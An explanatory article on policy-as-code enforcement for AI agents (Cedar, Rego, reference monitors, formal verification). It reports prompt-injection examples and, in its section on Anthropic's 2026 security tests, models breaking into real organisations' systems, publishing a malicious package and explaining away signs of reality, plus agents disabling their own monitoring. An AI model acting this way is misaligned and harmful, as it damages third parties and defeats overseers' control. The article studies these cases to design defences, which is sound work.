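# Policy as code for AI systems in security-critical use: enforcement, verification and audit

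## What policy as code is and how it is enforced

Policy as code is the practice of writing an organisation's rules in a formal language so that a program can apply them. Staff keep the rules in files under version control, test them before release, and can look up which version applied on a given day. *Machine-readable governance*, a September 2026 post from the Open Data Institute, a non-profit, describes the aim as putting regulatory and operational constraints into a form that data infrastructure can evaluate. The technique developed in ordinary access control, where the rules specify who may open which record. Companies and researchers now apply it to AI agents.

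An agent is a program, driven by a language model, that acts by calling tools. The model only produces text. When that text names a function, such as `process_refund`, and gives its arguments in an agreed format, the surrounding software treats it as a tool call, runs the function and returns the result to the model, which writes the next step. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) includes sending emails, querying databases and running production code among its examples of tool use. Seen from outside, an agent's run is a finite sequence of tool calls, and *VIGIL* (2026), a research system for monitoring agents, models it this way.

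The model reads the operator's instructions, the user's request, and every email and web page it fetches as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from other content. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the example of an agent arranging a family's trip and visa. The agent downloads the latest emails, and one of them, apparently from the visa office, asks for the passport to be sent to an outside address. The agent tries to send it. This is prompt injection, in which an agent treats text planted in the material it reads as an instruction.

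A company can write into the prompt that the agent must never send a passport to a stranger, or never refund more than 500 dollars. The model receives such a rule in the same input as the attacker's text, and the rule works only if the model follows it. Training makes this more likely but does not guarantee it, as Ciliberto and colleagues point out, and having a person approve every action defeats much of the purpose of delegating. A rule in a policy engine is a condition on execution, so the function runs only if the condition holds, regardless of what the model wrote or why. In the passport example, the check blocks the action because the recipient is not the approved consulate, and the software does not need to detect the injection. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, likewise holds that prompting may guide the model but authority belongs to the runtime policy.

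### One refund request, step by step

In the AWS manuals, *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a rule for a refund tool, written in Amazon's policy language Cedar. Identifiers aside, the rule permits `process_refund` when the user is John and the amount is below 500. Suppose it is the only rule in force.

The agent requests a refund of 450 dollars on order 12345 for a defective product. The request goes to a gateway, a server between agents and tools that all tool calls must pass through. The gateway is the enforcement point, the component that intercepts a request, obtains a decision and carries it out. It sends the policy engine the tool's name, the arguments and the user's identity, taken from a login token. The engine checks these against the rules and returns "allow" or "deny". John is logged in and 450 is below 500, so the engine returns "allow". The gateway then calls the tool and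 returns the result to the agent.

Now the agent requests a refund of 900, perhaps because a customer wrote that a manager had already approved it. The agent may even copy that claim into the request's free-text reason, but the rule does not check that field. The amount fails the test, so the permission does not match, and since there is no other rule, the engine denies the request. The gateway returns an error stating that no policy applies to the request and sends nothing to the refund tool. The agent can read the error and try something else.

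The engine refuses a refund of 900 because no rule permits it, even though no rule forbids it. This convention is called deny by default, and Cedar's documentation notes that under it an empty set of rules denies everything. Under a second convention, deny overrides, one matching prohibition defeats any number of permissions. If the shop added a rule forbidding refunds on orders under fraud review, the engine would refuse John's refund of 450 on such an order even though the permission still matched. Some engines have a third answer besides allow and deny. In *Agentao*, a rule can also send the call to a person for confirmation. If the engine crashes or times out, it may return no answer. An enforcement point that then refuses the action fails closed, and one that lets it proceed fails open.

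The split between deciding and enforcing is much older than language models. An ISO framework of 1996 already had an "access decision function" and an "access enforcement function". In 2001 two industry bodies defined the terms now in common use, policy decision point and policy enforcement point. The standards organisation OASIS built XACML, an XML language for access rules, around the pair and released the first version in 2003. XACML was meant to make security policy easier to administer. In a large firm, the IT, legal, finance and personnel departments each own part of the policy, while mail servers and remote-access systems, each configured separately, enforce it. Changing a rule was expensive and unreliable, and nobody could see all the rules in force in one place. XACML gave firms one language for all of them, and its standard ways of combining rules include deny overrides. Later engines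 kept the architecture but dropped the XML. Open Policy Agent's *Introduction* describes a general-purpose engine, with a rule language called Rego, that accepts any structured data as input and leaves enforcement to the software that queries it. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft from February, restates XACML's model without tying it to XML.

### Where rules can bind

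The refund cap governs an action that the model outputs. Most current work on agents focuses on this kind of control. *ConfGuard* (2026), which presents a monitor for agents that schedule industrial maintenance, describes a deterministic policy outside the model as the dominant defence pattern.

Rules can also control what data reaches a model. A hospital might let an agent read records for billing but not for marketing. The ODI is studying such rules because agents make "purpose drift" easy. They move within seconds from a file to a database to generated code, combining data that people provided for different purposes. Restricting input is attractive because a model cannot leak data it has never read. But the right decision depends on which agent is requesting the data, what it is trying to do and the context, and the ODI leaves open whether static rules are adequate.

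Policy can also be enforced in the environment where the agent runs, which is the last of the places to enforce it. Companies use Open Policy Agent to check configurations for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many servers, and for the automated pipelines that build and release code. A rule might require that an agent's machine have no route to the internet. The rule takes effect before the agent starts, and if the configuration is right, it also covers actions that aren't tool calls, such as network traffic from a script the agent wrote.

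### The reference monitor

A gateway is of little use if the agent can bypass it. The US Air Force had a similar concern in 1972, when it wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer and any of them might write a program to seize control of it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the idea of a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do.

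Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because a check that an attacker can alter is useless. It must run every time. Any program allowed to skip it becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

The study applied these requirements to a commercial Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each program to its own memory, but this check did not always run, because the hardware suspended it for most of the time that the operating system was working on a program's behalf. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Teams hired to break into such systems had so far always succeeded.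 Anderson added that even a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown.

The Air Force's malicious user is a good model for a hijacked agent, which also uses legitimate access for someone else's ends. For the refund agent, tamper-proof means that the agent cannot write to the gateway or the rules. *Trident* (2026), a research design in which a language model drafts the rules at the start of each task, forbids new rules mid-task. If a blocked call could prompt the drafting model to write a new permission, the planning model would in effect control the policy, so blocked calls go to the user instead. Running every time means that the agent has no password or network route that would let it reach the refund tool directly. The size requirement counts against using a second language model as the monitor, because nobody can test one exhaustively, whereas a check that compares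 a number with 500 is easy to verify.

Anderson also listed what the concept leaves out, including proof of who the user is. The refund rule has the same gap, so the engine treats anyone who steals John's login token as John.

### What a monitor cannot enforce

Even a perfect monitor has limits, which the Cornell computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out in 2000. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considers any mechanism that watches a program's steps and halts the program when it is about to break a rule. The mechanism has only the run in front of it. It has no access to the other runs the program might have had, or to the future. Write σ for a run, finite or infinite, and p(σ) for "σ is acceptable". An enforceable rule then has to meet three conditions:

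- It judges each run by itself. A program complies if p(σ) holds for every one of its runs.
- A finite run τ that is unacceptable stays unacceptable however it continues: if p(τ) is false, so is p(τσ) for every continuation σ. The program might stop at τ, so the monitor must block τ without waiting to see whether later steps would put things right.
- Every unacceptable run goes wrong at a definite step: if p(σ) is false, p is already false for the first *i* steps of σ, for some finite *i*.

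Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties in the technical sense, meaning that nothing bad happens at any point in the run. Schneider's standard example is the rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file. The second state does not permit sending, so the monitor stops the program at its first attempt to send a message.

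A monitor cannot enforce the rule that every customer who pays eventually gets the service. However long a customer has waited, the service may still come, so the monitor can never establish that the rule has been broken. It can enforce a weaker rule that, once a customer has paid, the provider may do nothing except serve that customer, but a provider that stops working also complies with this rule. Setting a deadline in seconds turns the stronger rule into a safety property, but the monitor still cannot enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal study of when people may rely on AI systems, states the general condition that a safeguard can suppress only events that the system controls and can base its decisions only on what it observes.

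Secrecy does not meet the first condition, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret were different, and a single run does not show this. Monitors that aim to stop leaks therefore enforce a stricter policy, such as the ban on sending after reading, which also blocks some harmless runs.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies the analysis to agents, whose actions often cannot be undone. A counter for each recipient and day can enforce a daily cap on total transfers to any one recipient. The refund rule shows why the running total matters, since a rule that checks each call separately would allow two refunds of 450 and the customer would receive 900. A check that must allow or block each call immediately, before it executes, cannot guarantee that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. An allowed payment cannot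 be reversed if no confirmation follows, and blocking it could stop a run that would have complied. A monitor that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived would be able to enforce this rule.

Ray's assistant also has a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, which is difficult to enforce for a different reason. The rule is a safety property, but a person or system has to recognise personal information, and any such judge makes mistakes. Ray shows that, for a single decision, the information available to the judge fixes the best possible trade-off between missed violations and false alarms.

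Schneider's monitor halts the program, which would be a drastic response to an agent that requests 50 dollars too much. The monitor in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) instead pauses the call, computes the state the call would lead to, and tests that state against the policy. If the test fails, the monitor discards the computed state and sends the agent an explanation so that the agent can try another way. Schneider had already established that letting monitors notify the program does not change which rules they can enforce.

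The theory has two practical consequences. First, several monitors run together enforce all of their rules at once. For example, *ConfGuard*, which rejects maintenance commands that are physically inconsistent with a calibrated model of the machine, can run beside a monitor that tracks where a value came from. Second, a monitor that refuses everything enforces every safety property, because blocking more never violates one. A figure for attacks stopped therefore means little without the agent's utility, the share of legitimate tasks it still completes.

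### Safe AI and the safe use of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, make the general case for putting the safeguard outside the model. They observe that engineers treat the AI components of a self-driving car as untrusted black boxes, because nobody knows exactly how they work, and guard them at run time with other software. Bloomfield and Rushby disagree with developers' tendency, as AI makes up more of a system, to move from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" and try to make the model itself trustworthy. Training suppresses harmful outputs imperfectly, because a model has huge numbers of individually rare defects, and fine-tuning and prompt-writing have the same weakness. They call the alignment of opaque models intractable, and they want policy makers to encourage or require external monitoring, partitioning and fail-safe mechanisms, particularly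 in high-risk uses.

One objection to monitors is that they protect only against harms someone can specify. Bloomfield and Rushby lend this some support by conceding that correctness is hard to specify and check for general agents that write software, do research or handle correspondence. Ciliberto and colleagues note that a car crash is easy to describe, but it is hard to list every situation in which braking or steering leads to one. In their design, the parties state only what must stay true, such as that a trip costs at most 2,000 euros including fees, and the agent must attach a machine-checkable proof of this to every call. This shifts much of the work from the author of the rules to the agent. Someone still has to specify the right conditions, however, and Ciliberto and colleagues accept that enforcement cannot fix an agreement that specifies the wrong ones.

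Deny by default partly weakens the reply. In the worked example in *Trident*, an agent may write to a colleague, Jane, and to a caterer's contact on file, and may pay the caterer once. An injected email instructs it to send the attendee list elsewhere. A rule written before anyone had read the email blocks the call, and the rule's author did not have to anticipate the attack. Permitted calls can still do harm, such as a refund of 450 to a fraudster, a damaging message to the right address, or a bad line in a file the agent is allowed to edit. The external check does not prevent these harms, so an organisation that relies on one still has good reason to want a well-behaved model.

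### Three questions to ask of any deployment

An engine can enforce a policy correctly even when the policy doesn't say what its writers intended. In the refund example, the requirement in AWS's text allows refunds of "$500 or less", but the code permits only amounts below 500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. Larger gaps arise where a rule's terms have to match what happens in the world. Schneider warns that a ban on sending messages protects only if its definition of "send" covers every way the system can send them, including obscure ones. Testing the rules on scenarios, or proving what follows from them, can expose such gaps.

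Policy may not be enforced on everything that passes through a gateway. According to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, the gateway evaluates policy only for tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside systems. MCP also carries ready-made prompts and resources such as documents, which the gateway always allows through. A company could have flawless refund rules and still have no control at the gateway over the text that reaches its agent through these prompts and resources.

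To check enforcement afterwards, an auditor needs each request, the decision, the version of the rules that produced it, and some assurance that nobody has edited the record since. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service logs every enforcement decision, which covers part of this. But a gateway's log lists only the calls that reached the gateway. If a refund bypassed it, the auditor would have to compare the log with the payments that actually left the account to find it.

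## Anthropic's 2026 security tests: checking an environment before an agent runs

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests. The company had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. On 30 July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth and revised Anthropic's first explanation. The models needed an open network route to reach these systems, and a program can check for open routes before a test starts.

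The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic runs them before release to measure how well a model can hack, so it had left off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Irregular, an outside firm, built the environments, and the models were supposed to attack machines inside a closed network. The models were told in the prompts that there was no internet access, but not which systems were in scope. Because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies, machines in the environments were online, and neither company knew.

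OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment, which prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own old test runs and led it to discover the incidents. The search missed the fourth incident, which dated from January and was found in August. Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was continuing (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

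### What the models did

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in the chat application of a made-up company. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions, it searched more widely and found a real company with nearly the same name. The model's container, the isolated compartment in which its software ran, had a direct connection to the internet. The model downloaded the real company's user records and deleted an account. In its written reasoning, it described the website as real but treated it as part of the exercise because the exercise network could reach it. This company was attacked in four separate runs.

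Inside its exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found credentials that gave it internet access. A document in the scenario contained instructions for staff to install a software package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so the model published a malicious package under that name. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security vendors that scan new packages. One of the systems leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the vendor's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

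The environment shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model could reach the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack, and it searched for the flag there, scanned neighbouring addresses and broke into an outside organisation's systems. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but that may have been luck, since it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

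In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this, and seven more attempts also failed. It then left the test environment by the same path as the research model, took administrator control of a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

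### How Anthropic judged the incidents

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to have mistaken the real internet for a simulation. By September it had concluded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now says the models' reasoning was biased, explaining away evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they pursued a narrow task recklessly. Anthropic is most concerned about Mythos 5. When researchers showed separate copies of that model each tool output from the run on its own, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the systems as real for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the incidents and no goal beyond the exercise.

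Anthropic also tested whether a written rule would have restrained Mythos 5. Researchers replayed parts of the run with an added reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. These replays began in the middle of an attack, so they do not measure how well a clear scope in the original prompt would have worked. Anthropic thinks such a prompt would probably have kept the models off the internet. Still, the drop after three turns suggests that a written rule may lose its effect over a run of nearly 1,900 actions.

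Language-model monitors had mixed results on the old transcripts. One that reviews transcripts after the fact flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. It flagged about 50% when that reasoning was removed. A classifier from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked too much like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier was instructed not to block. Newer monitors, built to stop sandbox escapes as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. A rule about network routes avoids both problems, because it does not read the model's reasoning or judge whether an attack is part of the exercise.

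### A launch rule in Rego

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers of unreleased models with reduced safeguards to default to a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's API, the interface through which software queries the model. Testers should verify this configuration before every evaluation.

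Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose policy engine, can automate that verification. The example here is illustrative and does not come from Anthropic or Irregular. The program that launches containers sends OPA the container's configuration as JSON, a text format for structured data, and OPA's rules read it under the name `input`. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* explains that a rule in Rego gives a name a value if all the conditions in the rule's body hold. If several rules share a name, only one of them needs to hold. If none does, the name is "undefined" unless the author has supplied a default.

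```rego
package launch

permitted := {"model-api.example:443", "target.example:443"}

default allow := false

allow if {
    every route in input.outbound {
        route in permitted
    }
}
```

The second line of code lists the destinations the container may reach. The last rule sets `allow` to true if every outbound route in the configuration is on that list. Otherwise the default applies and `allow` is false. Three configurations give these results:

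| Outbound routes in the configuration | `allow` |
|---|---|
| `["model-api.example:443", "target.example:443"]` | true |
| `["model-api.example:443", "0.0.0.0/0"]` | false |
| no `outbound` field | false |

The entry `0.0.0.0/0` matches every IPv4 address, and the rule is meant to catch mistakes like this. The launching program is the enforcement point and should fail closed, starting the container only if the result is "true".

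The configuration with no `outbound` field shows why the rule denies by default. If the rule instead allowed every launch except those with a route off the allowlist, the missing field would leave the refusal condition undefined. The refusal would not apply, and the container would start with its routes unknown. By contrast, the rule allows a container whose `outbound` list is empty, because `every` is true of an empty list.

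### Testing the rule

Rules are programs and can have bugs, so Open Policy Agent (OPA) includes a framework for unit tests, which run a piece of code on a fixed input and compare the result with the expected one. OPA's *Policy Testing* explains that a test is an ordinary Rego rule whose name begins with `test_`, and that the keyword `with` substitutes made-up data for the real input.

```rego
package launch_test

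import data.launch

test_open_internet_refused if {
    not launch.allow with input as {
        "outbound": ["model-api.example:443", "0.0.0.0/0"]
    }
}
```

The command `opa test .` runs every test in the directory and reports whether each one passed. Open Policy Agent describes it as a common error to write a rule that holds if *some* item meets a condition when the author means *every* item. This test would catch that error. With `some`, the rule would accept the configuration above because one of its two routes is on the list, so the test would fail and the author would find the mistake before any agent ran.

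A rule that refused every launch would also pass this test, so a second test is needed to check that a correct configuration is allowed. OPA's coverage report would reveal if this second test were missing, since it marks any rule whose body was never true during testing. `opa test` also reports success if it finds no tests, for example because someone misspelled a name. The `--fail-on-empty` option makes this a failure, which matters when an automated pipeline relies on the result.

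### Which incidents could the rule have stopped?

This answer is an inference from Anthropic's descriptions of how each model got out, not a finding by Anthropic. Nobody has run the rule on the original configuration files.

Opus 4.7 is the clearest case because its own container had direct internet access. If the configuration listed that route, the rule would have blocked all four runs. The research model and the early Opus 4.6 got out through other machines in the exercise. Their own containers may have had routes only to permitted targets, in which case the rule as written would have let them start. Mythos 5 probably belongs with them, since it needed credentials from inside the exercise to get online. A tester would therefore have to apply the rule to every machine in the environment, including those the model is supposed to break into. This broader check could have stopped all four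 incidents if the configuration files listed the open routes.

That proviso may not hold. If Irregular's files declared internet access and Anthropic had assumed there was none, the check would have exposed the misunderstanding before the first run. But if the files described a closed network and the machines got online some other way, the check would have approved every launch. The check should also use the file from which the software builds the network, because the prompts stated that there was no internet access, and a rule that relied on a similar statement on a form would have accepted it.

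Such a rule would not have prevented other incidents from the same summer. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, which a configuration file would not list. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, but Anthropic notes that the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

### Blocking traffic while the agent runs

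A launch check reads the declared configuration once, but the running network can differ from it. An administrator may open a firewall by hand, or a machine may restart with other settings. The runs in the four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, long enough for such changes to occur. A reference monitor, by contrast, has to check every relevant action.

The environment therefore also needs a block on outbound traffic at run time. A firewall outside the containers checks each new connection against the list of permitted destinations and drops any to a destination not on it. The firewall has to cover the target machines too, or a model could use one as a relay. This block would have stopped Mythos 5 from reaching PyPI, whatever it believed about its surroundings. Anthropic reports that its own computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. For its internal evaluations,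 it has added a classifier that watches for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

The launch check is still useful because people can also misconfigure a firewall. A live probe can catch some cases where the network doesn't match the file. Anthropic asks its partners to have the model under test first analyse the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. A simpler probe would try to reach an outside address from each machine. The launching program could add the result to the input, and the rule could require that the connection failed, though this would rule out only the routes the probe tried.

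Launch rules can cover more than routes. Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each exercise is solvable, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for other ways to do it. The research model started searching after its target expired at 24 hours. A rule comparing the target's lifetime with the run's time limit would have caught that mismatch, if both numbers were in the configuration.

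All of this assumes that the agent cannot change the rules. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agent must not have write access to the policy files, the list of permitted destinations, the tests or the launching program. With Rego, the protection must cover every location from which OPA loads rules, not just the file that contains the original rule, because rules with the same name are alternatives even when they come from different files.

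## Cedar at Amazon: checking one tool call at a time

A launch rule can determine which machines an agent may reach, but not whether it may refund 450 dollars on a particular order, because the amount and the order are unknown until the agent makes the request. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, checks such requests one at a time in Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. The rules are written in Cedar, the language of the refund cap described earlier. Cedar's developers have proved properties of how it makes decisions, and they have built a tool that compares two sets of rules over every possible request, which testing cannot do.

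### Principal, action, resource and context

A Cedar request has four parts: the principal (who is asking), the action, the resource it affects, and the context, a record of further details. A policy begins with `permit` or `forbid`, followed by its scope, which names the principals, actions and resources it covers, and then any conditions, each introduced by `when` or `unless`. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy's meaning by turning it into a single true-or-false expression that joins the scope and conditions with "and".

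The engine collects the policies whose expression is true for the request. Call the matching permits P and the matching forbids F. The decision is then:

allow if and only if F = ∅ and P ≠ ∅

The engine denies the request in every other case. Both deny-by-default and deny-overrides follow from this rule, and the order of the policies makes no difference.

AgentCore's gateway builds the request from two sources, as AWS's *Policy Overview* shows with a refund call. The user's login token supplies the principal and tags such as the user's role. The agent's tool call supplies the tool's name, which becomes the action, and the arguments, which the gateway places in `context.input`. The resource is the gateway itself.

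The following illustrative policy set lets support staff refund up to 500 dollars and bars refunds on orders more than 90 days old. The gateway's identifier is shortened.

```cedar
permit (
    principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
) when {
    principal.hasTag("role") &&
    principal.getTag("role") == "support" &&
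    context.input.amount <= 500
};

forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
) when {
    context.input.orderAgeDays > 90
};
```

Suppose an agent working for a support employee makes three requests:

| Refund requested | Permit matches | Forbid matches | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 dollars, order 12 days old | yes | no | allow |
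| 900 dollars, order 12 days old | no | no | deny |
| 450 dollars, order 120 days old | yes | yes | deny |

The first request meets every condition of the permit, including the role in the token. The second exceeds the cap, so P is empty. The third matches the permit, but the forbid overrides it.

Cedar treats a policy that ends in an error as not matching. This is harmless for a permit, because the request then lacks a permission, but an error in a forbid can let through a request the policy was meant to block. If the tool treats `orderAgeDays` as optional and the agent leaves it out, the comparison with 90 produces an error, the forbid does not match and Cedar allows the refund. Testing first whether the argument is present prevents the error, but the forbid still does not match, so Cedar still allows the refund. A safer version puts the limit in the permit, as `context.input.orderAgeDays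 <= 90`, so that a call without an age matches no permit.

### How AgentCore applies the rules

Policies have to fit a schema that lists the tools and the types of their arguments. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, AgentCore generates the schema from the tool descriptions at the gateway. An author who misspells `amount` therefore gets an error message instead of a rule that never works. The cap above is valid if the refund tool declares its amount as an `integer`, which Cedar receives as a whole number. If the tool declares a `number` instead, Cedar receives a decimal, which needs a different comparison, and the cap fails validation.

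When an agent asks for the list of tools, the gateway also leaves out any that the current policies would always deny. A model could still guess a hidden tool's name or find it in an injected email, so AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* goes a little too far when it argues that a model can't attempt to use a tool it doesn't know exists. The gateway still checks each call when it arrives, so the protection does not depend on hiding tools.

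A company can test its rules before enforcing them. In `ENFORCE` mode, the default, the gateway carries out the engine's decisions. In `LOG_ONLY` mode, the engine computes and records every decision, but the gateway blocks nothing. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a separate setting on each policy, `ACTIVE` or `LOG_ONLY`, so a company can try out one new rule while the others remain in force. The engine's mode takes precedence over this setting. An auditor who finds the refund cap marked `ACTIVE` must therefore also check the engine's mode at that gateway, because in `LOG_ONLY` mode the gateway would let a 900-dollar refund through.

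The service counts the requests whose outcome a trial policy would have changed. If the count stays at zero while the shop tries out its 90-day rule, AWS takes this as a sign that enforcing the rule will not block current traffic. A zero count is not evidence that the rule would stop a bad refund, since perhaps nobody asked for a refund on an old order during the trial. The service evaluates each trial policy separately against the active ones, so the counts do not show how two new policies would interact.

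### What Amazon proved about the engine

The decision rule fits on one line, but the engine that applies it is a much larger program, written in Rust. Amazon's developers also wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a programming language with a proof assistant that checks mathematical proofs about programs. The model and the proofs of its main properties took about six months, according to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*. Cutler and colleagues list five properties:

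- **Forbid trumps permit.** If any forbid matches, the decision is deny.
- **Default deny.** If no permit matches, the decision is deny.
- **Explicit allow.** If the decision is allow, some permit matched.
- **Sound slicing.** To save time, the engine evaluates only policies whose scope could cover the request's principal and resource. No policy that it skips could have matched.
- **Validation soundness.** A policy that passes validation never fails at run time because of a type mismatch or a missing attribute, as long as the request and the stored data fit the schema.

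The properties about permits and forbids follow almost immediately from the decision rule. The developers learned more from proving validation soundness, and Cutler and colleagues single out that proof among those that revealed bugs in the design. Validation soundness also matters for security, because an error can silently disable a forbid. However, validation does not rule out every error, and Cutler and colleagues describe validated policies as "(mostly) error-free".

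These proofs are about the Lean model, but applications run the Rust engine. The developers use differential random testing to check that the two agree. A generator produces random policies, data and requests, both versions evaluate them, and the test fails if the answers differ. Cutler and colleagues report that their random testing, which also checks some properties of the Rust code directly, found nearly two dozen bugs. The testing makes a serious mismatch unlikely, but a bug could remain in cases that the generator rarely produces.

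### Does the new policy set allow anything the old one denied?

Even when the engine is proven to follow the rules, a rule itself can be wrong. Unit tests like those for the launch rule catch such mistakes only on inputs that someone thought to try. Cedar's developers therefore also translate policies into logical formulas for an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist.

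Suppose a manager at the shop wants tighter control over large refunds on old orders. An employee responds by adding a condition to the forbid:

```cedar
when {
    context.input.orderAgeDays > 90 &&
    context.input.amount > 100
};
```

The rule is longer and may look stricter. To check, write *s* for "the token's role is support", *a* for the amount and *d* for the order's age in days. Each policy set allows a refund under these conditions:

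Old = *s* ∧ (*a* ≤ 500) ∧ ¬(*d* > 90)

New = *s* ∧ (*a* ≤ 500) ∧ ¬(*d* > 90 ∧ *a* > 100)

The solver searches for a request that makes New true and Old false. New requires *s* and *a* ≤ 500. Given those, Old can be false only if *d* > 90, and for such an order New is true only if *a* ≤ 100. The query therefore reduces to:

New ∧ ¬Old = *s* ∧ (*a* ≤ 100) ∧ (*d* > 90)

One solution is a refund of 50 dollars on an order 120 days old. The old policy set denied that refund and the new one allows it, because adding a condition to a forbid makes it apply less often. The solver might also return an amount of −50, which would show the policy author that neither version has a lower limit.

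The reverse query checks whether the old set allowed anything that the new one denies. The old set requires *d* ≤ 90, and the new set's `forbid` policy never matches such an order, so the query has no solution. The new set is strictly more permissive.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, which announced the open-source version of this tool in June 2025, lists four possible verdicts for a comparison of two policy sets: more permissive, less permissive, equivalent, and incomparable, where each set allows something the other denies. In its example, users of a photo-sharing application may see their own photos and other people's public image files. A developer splits the single policy into three, one of which forbids access to private files. The tool reports the new set as less permissive, because the forbid policy also blocks owners from seeing their own private photos. Moving the privacy condition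 into the permit policy for public images makes the two sets equivalent.

### How the translation works

For a realistic policy set, a program called the symbolic compiler writes the formulas. It represents the unknown request and the stored data as variables, with whole numbers as 64-bit integers and optional attributes as values that may be absent. It assigns a special value to any expression that would cause an error, so the formulas also cover the case where Cedar skips a forbid policy because of an error.

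Groups are harder because Cedar lets a user belong to a team, and that team belong to another, but never in a circle. Without this rule, a solver could report a difference between two policy sets that arises only if team A belongs to team B and B belongs to A. Stating the rule for all possible teams would make some questions undecidable, and the solver could run out of time or give no answer. But any one policy refers to a limited number of users, teams and resources, so the compiler imposes the rule on only these, which Cutler and colleagues prove is enough.

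Cutler and colleagues proved that, for any two conditions that pass validation, the formula "these two conditions differ" has no solution exactly when the conditions agree on every well-formed request that fits the schema. This rules out both missed differences (the translation is sound) and false alarms (it is complete). In 2024 the proof was on paper. By the June 2025 release, AWS had written the compiler and proved both properties in Lean. The result still depends on a separate solver, CVC5, handling the formula correctly. When Cutler and colleagues tested three example applications, translating and solving took about 75 milliseconds on average.

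AgentCore runs part of this analysis when a company attaches policies to a gateway. For example, it rejects a permit that requires a customer's tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", where the author meant "or". It can also detect a permit that has no effect because a forbid covers every request it would allow. An author can turn these checks off, and the sample command in AWS's instructions for log-only policies sets the validation mode to ignore all findings. The open-source tool compares an old policy set with a new one from the command line. A company could run it in its release pipeline and require a second person's approval for any change the tool labels "more permissive".

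### Cedar and Rego

Cedar can be analysed this way because its designers left some features out of the language. The launch rule in the previous section shows where this starts to matter. Cedar could express the basic version, since it can test whether one set (the permitted destinations) contains another (the container's routes). The broader version has to check every route of every machine in the environment. Rego does this with one `every` inside another. The Cedar grammar in Cutler and colleagues' paper has no way to test a condition on each member of a set, so the launching program would have to make a separate request for each machine.

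Rego also has functions for regular expressions and network access, and policy authors can define their own ways of combining rules. As a result, nobody can build an equally complete analyser for it. Rego derives from Datalog, a logic-programming language, and no algorithm can decide for every pair of Datalog programs whether they are equivalent. Tools could still analyse restricted kinds of Rego policy. Cutler and colleagues add that Rego has no built-in notion of "allow" or "deny", so each author has to create one, as the launch rule did with its default of false, and later readers have to work out the convention.

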